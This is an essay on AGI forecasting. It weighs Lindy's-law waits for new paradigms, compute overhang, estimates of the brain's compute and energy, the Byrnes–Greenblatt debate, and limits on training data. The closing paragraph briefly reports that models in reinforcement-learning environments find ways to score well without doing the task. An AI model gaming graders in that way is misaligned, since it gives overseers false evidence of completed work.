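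Ruthenis wrote that if longer chains of reasoning solved mathematics, which he did not expect, it might invalidate the rest of his predictions. He mostly expected models to beat FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, by the end of 2025, so success on that benchmark would not by itself have made him doubt his predictions. According to QbitAI (September 2026), in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath's hardest tier, and Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, declared the tier saturated. The Next Web (October 2026), in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, reported another large batch of results, though OpenAI says those without formal proofs could contain errors. These results fall short of solving mathematics but come closer to it than he expected. Computers can check many answers in mathematics,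 however, so a supporter of the bear case can say that models have succeeded where he thought success was most likely.

Ruthenis's bear case also has a shorter timeline than its name suggests. He thought that few qualitative insights remained, and guessed that somebody would find a different approach, possibly only a slight tweak to the LLM, between 2030 and 2040. He is bearish relative to the AI companies, whose predicted dates he thought had almost nothing to do with what would happen.

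Two better-known sceptics, Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus, also think that the field needs something other than LLMs. LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, thinks that the first AGIs may use deep learning but will not be LLMs, according to Scott Alexander's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026). Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the field, expects them to combine insights from deep learning with something else. *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (Alliancy, September 2026) quotes LeCun calling LLMs "not a viable path". Neither man's view by itself implies a date for AGI.

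### Why researchers might find a shorter way

Yudkowsky argues for an earlier date because he thinks AI researchers, like shoppers, choose whatever is cheapest and arrives soonest. Cotra estimated the cost of one particular method, training a network of 300 trillion parameters with roughly ten trillion updates. If developers could not afford this until about 2050, anyone with a cheaper method would have three decades to reach AGI first. Yudkowsky thinks that is long enough for some big changes of method in a field with so many researchers.

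He did not claim to know which method would win. His example was mixture-of-experts, a technique for training a large network as a set of smaller pieces. He chose it partly because he did not expect much from it. If he had thought it promising, he would not have drawn attention to it.

Cotra's model already allows for better algorithms by halving the compute requirement every two to three years. Yudkowsky tested this smooth decline by running it backwards. At that rate, developers using only techniques from before 2017 should be able to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, with about twice the compute. Developers using only techniques from 2006 should be able to play Go at a professional level with 8 to 16 times the compute of AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players a decade later. Yudkowsky does not believe that much compute would have been enough, since in 2006 researchers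 were only beginning to train networks of more than a few layers.

If he is right, the requirement falls in jumps. That counts against Cotra's curve, but it doesn't favour an early date. If no amount of compute could have produced professional-level Go with the methods of 2006, then researchers in 2006 were in the position Lin thinks we are in today, and needed the next idea. The requirement can also stay the same for a long time between jumps.

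For people who insist on biological comparisons, Yudkowsky suggests picturing a range of compute requirements, from the amount needed to evolve brains by blind search down to the amount needed to run a single brain. As researchers learn more, the compute required by the most efficient known method moves from the first amount towards the second. He warns against using this picture to predict a date, because nobody knows how much more knowledge the next step takes, and a laboratory may already have some of that knowledge without having published it.

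Yudkowsky is much surer that better methods exist than of when anyone will find them. He writes that if gradient descent does produce the first AGI, it will be because AGI came too soon for anything more efficient, which he guesses, with three question marks, means before 2040. His imagined OpenPhil asks whether AGI must then come after 2040, since it would have to wait for the shift. Yudkowsky says no, because a fairly small change within deep learning, such as a version of mixture-of-experts that worked very well, would be enough to make Cotra's calculation obsolete. The length of the wait therefore depends on how large the new idea has to be.

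### How long is the wait for the next big advance?

In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander grants for the sake of argument that LLMs will never become AGI, and asks whether AGI must then be far away. He arranges the advances that led to today's systems in a family tree, on which AGI and LLMs must have some common ancestor. If that ancestor is recent, little is missing. He thinks AGI will very likely use neural networks, because the brain is one, and will probably use deep learning. The missing advance might then be as large as the transformer, the 2017 architecture behind LLMs, or at worst as large as deep learning itself, which he dates to 2010.

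For the wait he uses Lindy's law, the rule of thumb behind the earlier forecast from the record of failure since 1956, by which the median remaining wait equals the wait so far. It follows from a single assumption, that the present is equally likely to fall at any point in the gap between one big advance and the next. Let a be the years since the last advance and w the unknown years until the next. The fraction of the gap that has already passed is a ÷ (a + w), and by assumption this fraction is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The wait exceeds t years exactly when the fraction is below a ÷ (a + t), so

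P(wait longer than t) = a ÷ (a + t)

For the transformer, a is nine years, so the median wait is also nine years. There is a 25% chance of success within a ÷ 3, or three years, which is Alexander's figure. For deep learning, a is sixteen years, which gives a median wait of sixteen years and a 25% chance of success within a little over five. Alexander concludes that even someone who is certain that AGI needs such an advance should give a 25% chance that the advance arrives within three to five years, about as soon as people who think LLMs will lead to AGI expect AGI.

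The formula also gives a 25% chance that the wait will be longer than three times a, which is 27 years for the next transformer-sized advance and 48 years for the next one as large as deep learning. Alexander does not give these figures. Under the formula, the chance of a very long wait shrinks so slowly that the average wait is infinite.

The table applies the formula to the advances on his list that he dates to a specific year. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, and it turned LLMs into usable chatbots. Chain of thought lets a model work through written steps before it answers.

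| Size of the missing idea | Age in 2026 | 25% chance by | Median | 25% chance of arriving after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought (2024) | 2 years | Early 2027 | 2028 | 2032 |
| RLHF (2022) | 4 years | 2027 | 2030 | 2038 |
| Transformer (2017) | 9 years | 2029 | 2035 | 2053 |
| Deep learning (2010) | 16 years | 2031 | 2042 | 2074 |
| Multi-layer perceptron (1967) | 59 years | 2046 | 2085 | 2203 |

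The choice of row matters far more than the formula. Alexander stops at deep learning because it seems a reasonable way to reproduce the brain's learning on a computer, and Lin's objection applies to this step. Someone who thinks the brain has an architecture that deep learning cannot reach might reasonably use the bottom row.

In the worked example, the compute for known methods is ready at the start of 2032. With these waits, researchers have about a 39% chance of producing another transformer-sized advance by then, and a 26% chance of producing one as large as deep learning. If AGI needs a transformer-sized advance, its median arrival moves from 2032 to 2035, and the chance that it comes after the start of 2050 rises from zero to 28%. If it needs an advance as large as deep learning, the median moves to 2042 and that chance rises to 40%.

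The same arithmetic helps test Yudkowsky's argument. The chance of a transformer-sized advance before the start of 2050 is about 72%, and the chance of one as large as deep learning is 60%. If known methods would only produce AGI in 2050, a new advance would probably come first, even under a rule that allows for very long waits, though that advance would still have to lead to AGI. If there is enough compute in 2032, a new advance probably wouldn't come first. His argument was a good reply to Cotra's median, but it is a weaker one to anyone who expects enough compute within a few years.

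Alexander anticipates the objection that the easy discoveries come first. He answers that fields attract more researchers over time, which usually keeps the interval between advances roughly constant, and that AI has gained researchers unusually fast and will soon have help from AI itself. He therefore treats Lindy's law as a useful upper bound on the wait. The gaps on his own list shrink from 43 years, between the multi-layer perceptron and deep learning, to seven, five and two. But the latest entries are also smaller. RLHF was a smaller advance than deep learning, and advances from the past few years look larger now than they will in 2050. If only advances as large as deep learning count, the 43-year gap is the only well-dated one on the list.

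That gap also lets us test the rule. In 1976, nine years after the multi-layer perceptron, the rule would have given the same waiting times that it gives now for the transformer, with a median arrival date of 1985. Deep learning arrived in 2010, 34 years after the forecast. The rule would have given a 21% chance (9 ÷ 43) of waiting at least that long, so this doesn't refute it. But the rule would have been a poor upper bound on the wait. Alexander can fairly reply that AI was a tiny field in 1976.

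Another weakness is that the formula estimates when the next advance of a given size will come, which may not be the advance that AGI needs. Ruthenis refers to remaining insights in the plural. Suppose researchers find each idea at a constant rate, with a median wait of nine years. If AGI needs one idea, they have a 25% chance of finding it within 3.7 years. If it needs two and they can only look for the second after finding the first, the 25% point moves to 12.5 years and the median to almost 22. If they can look for both at once, the median is about 16. Alexander's conclusion rests on his early 25% point, which is delayed proportionally more than the median.

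### Does the compute already built shorten the step from idea to use?

A new method is of little use until someone trains a large model with it. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, which Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten calls the first commercially successful transformer-based project. If the next advance took as long to mature, the 25% date for a transformer-sized idea would move from 2029 to 2034, and the median from 2035 to 2040. Alexander expects the next advance to mature much faster. He argues that developers spent most of those five years scaling up, which they have now done. A laboratory that believed in a new method in 2030 could quickly give it enough compute to train a model the size of a human brain. People in the field use the term "overhang" for existing compute or knowledge that a new method could exploit at once.

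His own list casts some doubt on the account of those five years. It dates RLHF to 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, so part of the wait was for another idea, and spare compute would not have removed that part.

Spare compute also helps only if the new method can use it, and many methods cannot. Yudkowsky gives the example of the Netflix Prize, a million-dollar competition that began in 2006. The winning entry of 2007 averaged the results of 107 separate models. The obvious choice today would be to train one large model with the same compute. At that time, however, wider networks helped little and deeper ones did not work, so a laboratory with a modern data centre would have had almost no use for it. Yudkowsky also allows that the first AGI might contain a significant component that isn't a neural network.

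Still, frontier laboratories would adopt the methods that absorb compute, since compute is what they have. Ruthenis, who makes the bear case, also agrees with Alexander on this point, and expects less than a year between the discovery of the missing approach and catastrophe. For many of the possible ideas, the overhang probably does shorten the delay after discovery from five years to one or two, but it doesn't make the discovery happen sooner.

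### Do new methods arrive when the old ones stall?

Alexander's other claim would make the delay smaller still. He observes that new paradigms have in the past let scaling continue after older ones stopped turning extra compute into better results. While LLMs keep improving, he argues, the leading laboratories do not need a replacement and will not risk pursuing one. If LLMs stop improving, he expects a few months of confusion while the laboratories try proposals they already have, until one works and progress resumes where it left off, at the same speed. A forecaster could then extrapolate the present trend even if LLMs never become AGI.

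This is hard to reconcile with the argument from Lindy's law, which gives a median wait of nine years for an advance like the transformer, rather than a few months. The two estimates are compatible only if the replacement already exists and just needs testing at scale, in which case the transformer's age is irrelevant. He also expects the search to speed up because the field has so many researchers, but the laboratories with the most compute supposedly won't search until they are forced to. Academics and start-ups may search in the meantime, but they could not afford to test their ideas at scale.

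Neural network research once stalled for much longer than a few months. Yudkowsky notes that when Moravec published his forecast in 1988, researchers could train networks only about three layers deep, because in deeper ones the signals that adjust the parameters either faded away or blew up. Despite plenty of proposals, it was eighteen years later, in 2006, that Hinton and Salakhutdinov were just starting to publish a way round the problem. Recent events fit Alexander's claim better. By the time Ruthenis described the disappointing returns from larger training runs on text, in early 2025, developers already had chain of thought and could spend their compute on that instead, though Ruthenis doubts that it will go far enough.

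A forecaster can split their probability between a delay of months and one of decades. If a workable replacement more likely than not already exists, a stall barely moves the median date for AGI. The probability that nobody has had the idea yet should go to the long waits in the table above. Someone who thinks the present resembles 1988 would put most of their probability there.

### How far apart are people who share the premise?

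Everyone in the next table believes, or grants for the sake of argument, that AGI will probably use something beyond scaled-up LLMs. Lin and Yudkowsky wrote before ChatGPT came out and may have changed their minds since. Alexander reports no date for LeCun or Marcus.

| Whose view | What is missing | When stated | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin | Possibly an architecture that current methods and a feasible search would not reach | April 2022 | Possibly more than 30 years later than Cotra's |
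| Yudkowsky | A cheaper method than gradient descent on brain-sized networks | 2021 | Median "well before 2050" |
| Ruthenis | A few insights, above all how to stay on target through long tasks | March 2025 | 2030 to 2040, as a rough guess |
| LeCun | A deep learning system that is not an LLM | Reported in May 2026 | None reported |
| Marcus | Something to combine with deep learning | Reported in May 2026 | None reported |
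| Alexander, for the sake of argument | An advance as large as the transformer | May 2026 | Median 2035, with a 25% chance by 2029 |
| Alexander, for the sake of argument | An advance as large as deep learning | May 2026 | Median 2042, with a 25% chance by 2031 |

The middle of the range in Ruthenis's post is early 2035, and Alexander's Lindy calculation gives a median of 2035 for a transformer-sized advance. They arrive at similar dates even though Ruthenis was arguing that AI companies are too optimistic and Alexander that their critics are too relaxed. They differ mainly in how sure they are. The Lindy formula gives about a 30% chance that the advance comes before Ruthenis's range begins in 2030 and a 39% chance that it comes after the range ends in 2040. Ruthenis offers no statistical argument for his narrower range, only his judgement that what remains to be discovered is small.

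LeCun and Marcus would fall on different rows of Alexander's tree. LeCun keeps deep learning but rejects what came after it, so the idea he thinks is missing is about as big as the transformer. Marcus wants to add something from outside deep learning, which may be a larger step. Although they share the same objection to LLMs, this difference alone separates their implied median timelines by up to seven years.

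## Does the human brain show that AGI needs less compute than the models assume?

The human brain is the one working example of a general intelligence, and it learns with far less compute than Cotra's model assumes training AGI would take. Joseph Carlsmith, who studied the question for Open Philanthropy, estimated that about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would match the brain. At that rate, a 32-year-old's brain has used roughly 10²⁴ FLOP over about 10⁹ seconds. Cotra's medium-horizon anchor, to which she gave the most weight, is 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP. If developers could train AGI with as little compute as that person's brain has used, the anchor would be about ten orders of magnitude too high.

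Training runs passed 10²⁴ FLOP several years ago. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4, mostly in 2022, and that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4, its 2025 model. This is among the largest published estimates, but companies rarely disclose their numbers, and newer models may have used more.

The figure for the brain is also uncertain. Moravec's estimate of 10¹³ operations per second, based on the retina, gives a much smaller lifetime total than Carlsmith's number, while the futurist Ray Kurzweil's 2001 estimate of 2 × 10¹⁶ gives a larger one. Jacob Cannell, a programmer who has studied neuroscience and deep learning, puts thirty years of human learning at 10²³ to 10²⁵ FLOP in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023).

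| Estimate | Brain, operations per second | One lifetime | Grok 4's training run as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 10¹³ | 10²² | 50,000 |
| Carlsmith | 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ | 500 |
| Cannell | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ | 10²³ to 10²⁵ | 50 to 5,000 |
| Kurzweil | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 2 × 10²⁵ | 25 |

Cotra's lifetime anchor has a median of about 10²⁸ FLOP after adjusting for engineers being less efficient than biology. Grok 4 used about a twentieth of that in physical compute, but the anchor assumes 2020 algorithms, so it should be compared with effective compute. If effective compute has grown by a factor of 10.7 a year since GPT-3's 10²³ FLOP in 2020, it reached about 1.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 2025. On that estimate, developers have already tried roughly half of the anchor's range without getting AGI. This hardly changes Cotra's forecast, because she gave the lifetime anchor a weight of only 5%.

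Cannell also compares memory traffic. Over thirty years, a brain moves 10²³ to 10²⁵ bytes in and out of memory, because its synapses both store information and compute with it. The graphics processors (GPUs) that train AI systems can do 100 to 1,000 arithmetic operations in the time they take to move one byte. By that ratio, GPT-4's training moved at most about 2 × 10²³ bytes, and Grok 4's moved between 5 × 10²³ and 5 × 10²⁴. On this measure, AI training has only recently matched a human lifetime, and the factor of 500 in the table mostly disappears.

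### What can a forecaster infer from runs that have passed the brain?

One inference is that a lack of compute isn't what is holding back AGI. Yudkowsky makes this point in an imagined exchange with Moravec, who argues that once engineers have as much computation as evolution needed, they should be able to work out how to arrange it. Yudkowsky replies that, by the same reasoning, the supercomputers of 1988 should have been better at matching the vision and agility of spiders. If researchers lack knowledge instead, the date of AGI depends on when they acquire it, which could take decades.

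The other inference is that there is a compute overhang. If someone found a method as efficient as the brain's, a company with Grok 4's budget could give it 500 human lifetimes' worth of compute that same month, so AGI could follow the discovery quickly and arrive early.

Both arguments assume that a method is missing and that the compute for it already exists. They differ on how soon someone will find the method, and the size of the overhang is poor evidence of when that will happen.

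Cheap compute might help with the search, though. In a 2025 discussion of methods beyond language models, one participant estimated that 3 × 10²³ FLOP, perhaps as much computation as a brain does in a lifetime, cost about $200,000 and would cost about $30,000 five years later. At such prices many small groups can test theories at the scale of a brain, which almost nobody could do before, though they still have to come up with the theories. The participant thought this was a reason to give AGI about a 20% chance within a decade even if progress on language models stalled. Another participant disagreed, pointing out that neuroscientists have studied the brain for a long time without finding its central algorithm.

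Researchers might also find the right algorithm soon after they get the compute for it. In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, Mark Xu proposed that each algorithm works well over a limited range of compute, and that researchers then move to another that can use more. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, pointed out that if researchers always find the best available algorithm quickly, AI should match biology by the time it has biology's compute. By Moravec's figure, that point had already passed when she wrote in 2021, and by Carlsmith's it has passed since. Xu's view therefore holds only if the compute a brain uses in a lifetime is the wrong quantity to count, or if the brain's algorithm is not one that researchers find easily.

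A lifetime is arguably the wrong quantity, because evolution shaped the brain before birth and a lifetime's learning may be only the last stage of a much longer training run. However, the genome limits how much knowledge evolution could have passed on. It has about three billion base pairs, or 750 million bytes, while an adult brain has perhaps 10¹⁵ synapses. Even if every gene only set synapses, there would be about one byte for every 1.3 million of them. People must therefore learn nearly everything they know after conception. Evolution could still pass on a way of learning, and the lifetime figure leaves out the search that found it. A developer who doesn't know how the brain learns has to search too, which takes research even if it doesn't take FLOP.

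### Could a mind need fewer operations than a brain uses?

Yudkowsky goes further and is confident that someone who really understood minds could build one at least as powerful as a human's using fewer operations per second than the brain puts to good use. His first reason is that neurons are slow. A typical neuron can fire at most about 200 times a second, and neuroscientists have a rule of thumb that the brain finishes any quick perceptual task in no more than 100 consecutive steps. The brain compensates by doing an enormous number of operations in parallel. A fast processor can do the work of a thousand slow ones in turn, but the reverse is not generally possible, because each step may depend on the result of the one before. A chip may therefore need far fewer operations than the brain for some tasks.

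His second reason is precision. Transistors can add two 16-bit numbers exactly, while synapses are noisy, so a brain would need many more synapses than a computer needs transistors to get the same answer. It is much easier for a precise machine to imitate a noisy one than the reverse.

Both arguments are sound as far as they go, but present methods do not achieve these savings. Developers train neural networks on processors that perform thousands of multiplications at once, much as the brain does, and they often round the numbers heavily because networks tolerate the error. A method that used long chains of exact steps would have to work quite differently.

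His third reason concerns energy efficiency. ATP synthase, the enzyme that makes cells' fuel, may be close to 100% efficient, but it evolved more than 1.5 billion years ago. Neurons evolved later, and he estimates that their computation is about half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit. The brain's methods for general intelligence are newer still, so he doubts that they reach even 1% of the possible efficiency.

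The power a computer uses is the product of two numbers:

power = (operations per second) × (energy per operation)

At 10¹⁵ operations per second and 20 watts, the brain uses 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules per operation. If each operation took half a million times less energy, the brain would run on 40 microwatts, but it would still perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, and a lifetime would still take 10²⁴ FLOP. The energy figure is therefore not direct evidence about the compute requirement. It supports Yudkowsky's conclusion only by analogy, as an example of evolution leaving a recent design far from the optimum.

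Cannell disputes the example itself. The limit in question, the Landauer limit, is the least heat a computer must release to erase one bit, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature. In *Brain Efficiency*, he points out that this minimum applies only to a bit that is wrong half the time or takes infinitely long to change. A synapse also does more than flip a bit, since it roughly multiplies two quantities. Cannell estimates that doing this to 8-bit accuracy with analogue signals takes about 10⁵ electronvolts, or 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules, which is close to the energy the brain uses per operation.

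*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, posted in April 2023, replies directly to the physics argument. Critics in the comments asked why anyone should assume 8-bit accuracy or represent a number with tens of thousands of particles. A better-designed computer might also send a signal with one or two photons through a fibre instead of pumping thousands of ions through a membrane. So Cannell may be right that the brain is efficient for a machine built from wet cells, while Yudkowsky is right that other kinds of machine could do better.

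Who is right about the brain's efficiency matters less for forecasting AGI than either side's tone suggests. Several commenters objected that AI developers don't have to run their systems on a brain's energy budget, and by one commenter's account Cannell agreed that energy is not a tight constraint on early AGI. A computer using 100 times the brain's 20 watts would draw two kilowatts, which costs about 20 cents an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Cannell also expects training AGI to take only about as much compute as GPT-4, though he expects superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to need far more. So two people who disagree sharply about the brain's efficiency both think Cotra's central figures are too high.

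### Byrnes: a small computer and a long wait

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain's algorithms, made the strongest version of the low-compute argument in 2025. He believes that language models will never scale to superintelligence, whatever training and tools developers add, but he stated this as a premise and did not defend it at the time. His example of something the models could not do was founding a company and growing it to $1 billion in annual revenue with no human help. When a reader objected that hardly any people can do that either, Byrnes replied that it was an example of the remaining room for improvement, not his definition of AGI.

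Byrnes expects the missing method to resemble the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. The cortex consists of about 100 million similar units, each with roughly six layers of cells, and he thinks it more or less repeats one learning algorithm throughout. Little evolution separates humans from chimpanzees, yet humans invented farming, computers and rockets. He concludes that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that neuroscientists have not yet understood. They have dozens of contradictory theories of the six layers, and none has led to a simulation that does anything impressive.

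He thinks that once somebody understands it, a single gaming GPU could run a human-level system at human speed, and could even train one from scratch. He guesses that training would take a thousandth of the compute used for language models in 2022. With GPT-4 as the reference, that is 2 × 10²² FLOP. Ten of Nvidia's H100 chips, at about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each, would finish in 23 days, close to his guess of a couple of weeks. He bases his compute estimate largely on his views about which computations the brain performs.

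Computer chess offers one test of how plausible such a saving is. In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, Paul Christiano, another AI alignment researcher, compared Fritz, the program that won the 1995 world computer championship, with a much later program, Stockfish 8. Modern software would have won that tournament with about 50 times less spending on compute than the winner, and modern hardware with more than 1,000 times less. By comparison, Grok 4 used 25,000 times Byrnes's figure. But Christiano added that software looks far more important if the target is a modern standard of play, because the old algorithms could not make good use of modern amounts of compute. Byrnes predicts a change of that second kind, for which the saving has no obvious limit.

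Byrnes also expects the change to be abrupt, with only 0 to 30 person-years of research between the first impressive results of a brain-like method and superintelligence. *AI 2027*, a scenario published the same year, puts the equivalent gap in the millions of person-years. Language models become useful early because they imitate human writing, but Byrnes thinks they then struggle to get much beyond what people have written. A brain-like system would have to build its own understanding. He compares it with AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned board games by playing against itself. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled human takes a lot of work, and getting it far beyond that takes very little more. He expects a brain-like method to go from seeming irrelevant to superintelligence in two years or less.

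Byrnes expects superintelligence in "probably 5 to 25 years", or between 2030 and 2050, counting from 2025. He can't rule out 2030, since five years were enough to get from almost no language models to GPT-4, but he is sceptical of anything sooner because of where researchers in his field stand. He can't rule out 2050 either, since some problems with simple solutions stay unsolved for a long time. The middle of his range, 2040, is only three years before Davidson's median, though Davidson used a compute requirement many orders of magnitude higher. Lowering the requirement from 10³⁴ FLOP to 10²² removes the wait for compute, but researchers would still have to find the key idea.

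A very low requirement can even be an argument for a later date, because the less compute AGI needs, the longer people have had enough to build it and the more their failure counts. OpenAI used about 10²³ FLOP to train GPT-3, so if Byrnes's figure is right, companies have had enough compute for AGI since 2020 at the latest and have failed to build it for at least six years. The rule that the remaining wait equals the wait so far gives a median date of about 2032, with a 25% chance of a date after 2044. Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies rarely stay undiscovered for years after they become possible, but he gives suitcases with wheels and the original Bitcoin as examples that did.

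### Greenblatt: weaker versions come first

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that developers will get an inferior version of any new method before they get a good one. Developers may combine it with language models, so that its early gains add to the existing trend instead of breaking it. He also expects the method to work first at very large scale. He thinks someone with a much larger cluster will have trained a system that automates big parts of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU.

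He suggests that an early version of the method might need 1,000 times a human lifetime's compute to match top experts, and that improving it to the brain's efficiency would take a good while. A thousand lifetimes' compute is 10²⁷ FLOP, the same as Cotra's lifetime anchor before her adjustment and twice the estimated training compute of Grok 4. On these numbers, the surplus in the table above would be gone before the method became useful, and only the largest companies could try it. If compute needs halved every 16 months, the rate Cotra started from, a thousandfold improvement would take about 13 years, though developers with large enough budgets would not have to wait for it.

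Greenblatt cited the same kind of program as Byrnes to argue that going from human to superhuman takes substantial compute. The published training curve of AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's self-taught Go program, shows it rising from roughly the level of the world's 1,000th-best player to somewhat above the best between about hour 15 and hour 40. That is a gain of about 1.9 standard deviations of skill among human players for slightly less than three times the compute, which suggests around four standard deviations for each tenfold increase in compute.

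He thought the true rate was lower, because a curve from a single run can make progress look too fast. The final version of the program used a larger network and seemingly needed more compute to reach the same levels. He settled on two to four standard deviations per tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, going from a skilled amateur (two standard deviations above the median player) to a strongly superhuman player (7.5 above) would take 30 to 300 times the compute. For AI in general, he expected only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase around the level of top humans, so the same 5.5-deviation gain would take nearly 40,000 times the compute.

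| Standard deviations gained per tenfold compute | Compute to go from skilled to strongly superhuman | Time if effective compute grows 10.7 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 (Greenblatt's reading of AlphaGo Zero) | 30 to 300 times | 1.4 to 2.4 years |
| 1.2 (his expectation for AI in general) | About 38,000 times | About 4.5 years |

The last column assumes that developers start at the limit of what they can afford. If Byrnes is right that a brain-like method starts far below that limit, they could cover the whole climb at once with the compute they already have. The disagreement over speed is therefore largely about how efficient the first impressive version will be.

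Byrnes answered that weaker versions will exist but will not impress anyone, because language models will already be able to do the same things. He expects the new method to be nearly finished by the time it can do something language models can't. He also doubted that imitation would help, arguing that a person who automatically repeated whatever she heard would understand less than one who stopped to say that something made no sense. Greenblatt replied that models already transfer much of what they learn from imitation to new settings, and that a brain would probably do better still if engineers could add 10²⁶ FLOP of imitation on the best data.

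Other commenters discussed whether parts of the brain's method would be useful on their own. Evolution improves things by small steps, so each part of the brain's algorithm must have been useful when it appeared, which favours Greenblatt's view. But engineers who copy a steam engine part by part may find that it doesn't run until they fit the last part, which favours Byrnes's view. Researchers who combine parts of the brain's method with language models would be in a better position than those engineers, because language models already work.

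Greenblatt's view does not depend on language models reaching AGI. He expects the transition to take between six months and a few years, with some chance of about a decade. Even a decade is half the twenty-year span in which Byrnes expects the new method to arrive.

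## Do limits on training data make the date later?

Developers need training data as well as compute. In Cotra's medium-horizon case, a network that runs on 10¹⁶ FLOP per second takes 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP to train. By her formula, it goes through 3 × 10¹⁸ seconds of experience, or about 100 billion years. She thought a shortage of datasets might delay developers around 2025, but not for long, and Davidson left data out of his model. If they were wrong, developers may have to wait for data after they have enough compute.

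For language models, researchers can work out how much text a given amount of compute calls for. Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that developers get the best model for a fixed budget by training on about 20 tokens per parameter, a token being a piece of text that averages about 0.8 of an English word. Training costs about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so

tokens needed = √(20 × training FLOP ÷ 6)

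Ten times the compute therefore needs about 3.2 times the text.

### When does the text run out?

Epoch AI's *Will we run out of ML data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, November 2022) estimated that developers would use up high-quality text before 2026. The revised estimate in *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) puts the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The paper projects that developers would use up this stock between 2026 and 2032, most likely in 2028, with a training run of about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

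The date moved because other researchers had found that carefully filtered web pages can train a model better than books and scientific papers, and that a model can go through the same text several times without much loss. These findings raised the estimated stock from about 10 trillion tokens to about 300 trillion. But the largest training datasets had been growing 2.4 times a year, and at that rate a thirtyfold increase in the stock delays the shortage by about four years. The stock grows by at most 10% a year. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that even using private messages and closed social networks, if developers could, would delay the shortage by only a year and a half.

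Developers who run out of text can still train larger models on what they have. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that this could allow up to two more orders of magnitude of compute before the gains level off. That estimate may be too high, because its formula assumes that a shortage of text hurts models of every size equally. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that it hurts large models more than small ones, though the largest model tested had only 1.4 billion parameters.

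Suppose training text runs out at the start of 2028 and nothing replaces it. Effective compute had been growing by 1.03 OOMs a year, about 0.4 of which came from better algorithms, and only the algorithms keep improving without limit. The table shows when developers reach compute requirements they would otherwise have met in 2032 or 2042.

| Date with unlimited data | Larger models add two OOMs | Larger models add nothing |
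|---|---|---|
| Start of 2032 | Spring 2033 | Spring 2038 |
| Start of 2042 | Start of 2059 | Start of 2064 |

A complete halt in data delays the near forecast by one to six years and the distant one by about two decades. Running out of text therefore matters less for a forecast of AGI within a few years than it did for Cotra's, which had a median of 2052. All these delays assume that laboratories find no substitute, though they have been looking for one.

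### What have laboratories used instead?

One substitute is text written by models. Villalobos and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI's models were producing 100 billion words a day in early 2024. At that rate, a year's output would come close to the amount of high-quality text in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Models can produce enough text, but training on it may make them worse. *RePro* (2025) cites an experiment by Shumailov and colleagues in which successive generations of models, each trained on the output of earlier ones, degenerated rapidly.

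Developers get better results by having a model rewrite human documents than by having it write text from scratch. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026), text that a model had written from scratch was worse training data than every kind of rewriting. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, tested how far rewriting can stretch a fixed stock of human text. They trained a model on 5 billion tokens, then had it recast the documents as maths explanations, tables, tutorials or question-and-answer lists. A second model of the same size, trained on a mixture of originals and rewrites, beat the best model trained on the originals alone, at every size up to 3 billion parameters. It also beat the model that had done the rewriting.

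That is good evidence that a model can surpass the one that generated its training text, but weaker evidence that rewriting can replace new text at the frontier. The largest run in the study, which used a different and more abundant dataset, took 10²² FLOP, and Grok 4 took about 50,000 times as much. Rewriting also depends on human documents, and nobody has published a test of how many times developers can rewrite the whole web before models have nothing left to learn from it.

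Laboratories have put more of their effort into reinforcement learning, which needs tasks and a way to score them but no text to imitate. Chetan Rane of Scale AI, which supplies training data, said the method accounted for more than half of the company's training work, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier (Kantrowitz 2026, *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*). Each task is set in an environment, such as a copy of a spreadsheet program or a folder of faulty code, and a grader checks the result.

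Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in this business for Epoch AI's newsletter and heard that a task usually costs between $200 and $2,000. They also cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year, which at those prices would buy between 500,000 and 5 million tasks. Money is available, since OpenAI's projected compute bill for research and development in 2026 is about $19 billion. High-quality tasks are harder to get, because models find ways to score well without doing the task, and it takes many rounds of repair to stop them. One founder said that finding experts was fairly easy and managing them was the hard part. Peter McIntyre, who runs another environment company, told the AI news site Transformer that there are "only so many" top specialists to hire (*A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*).

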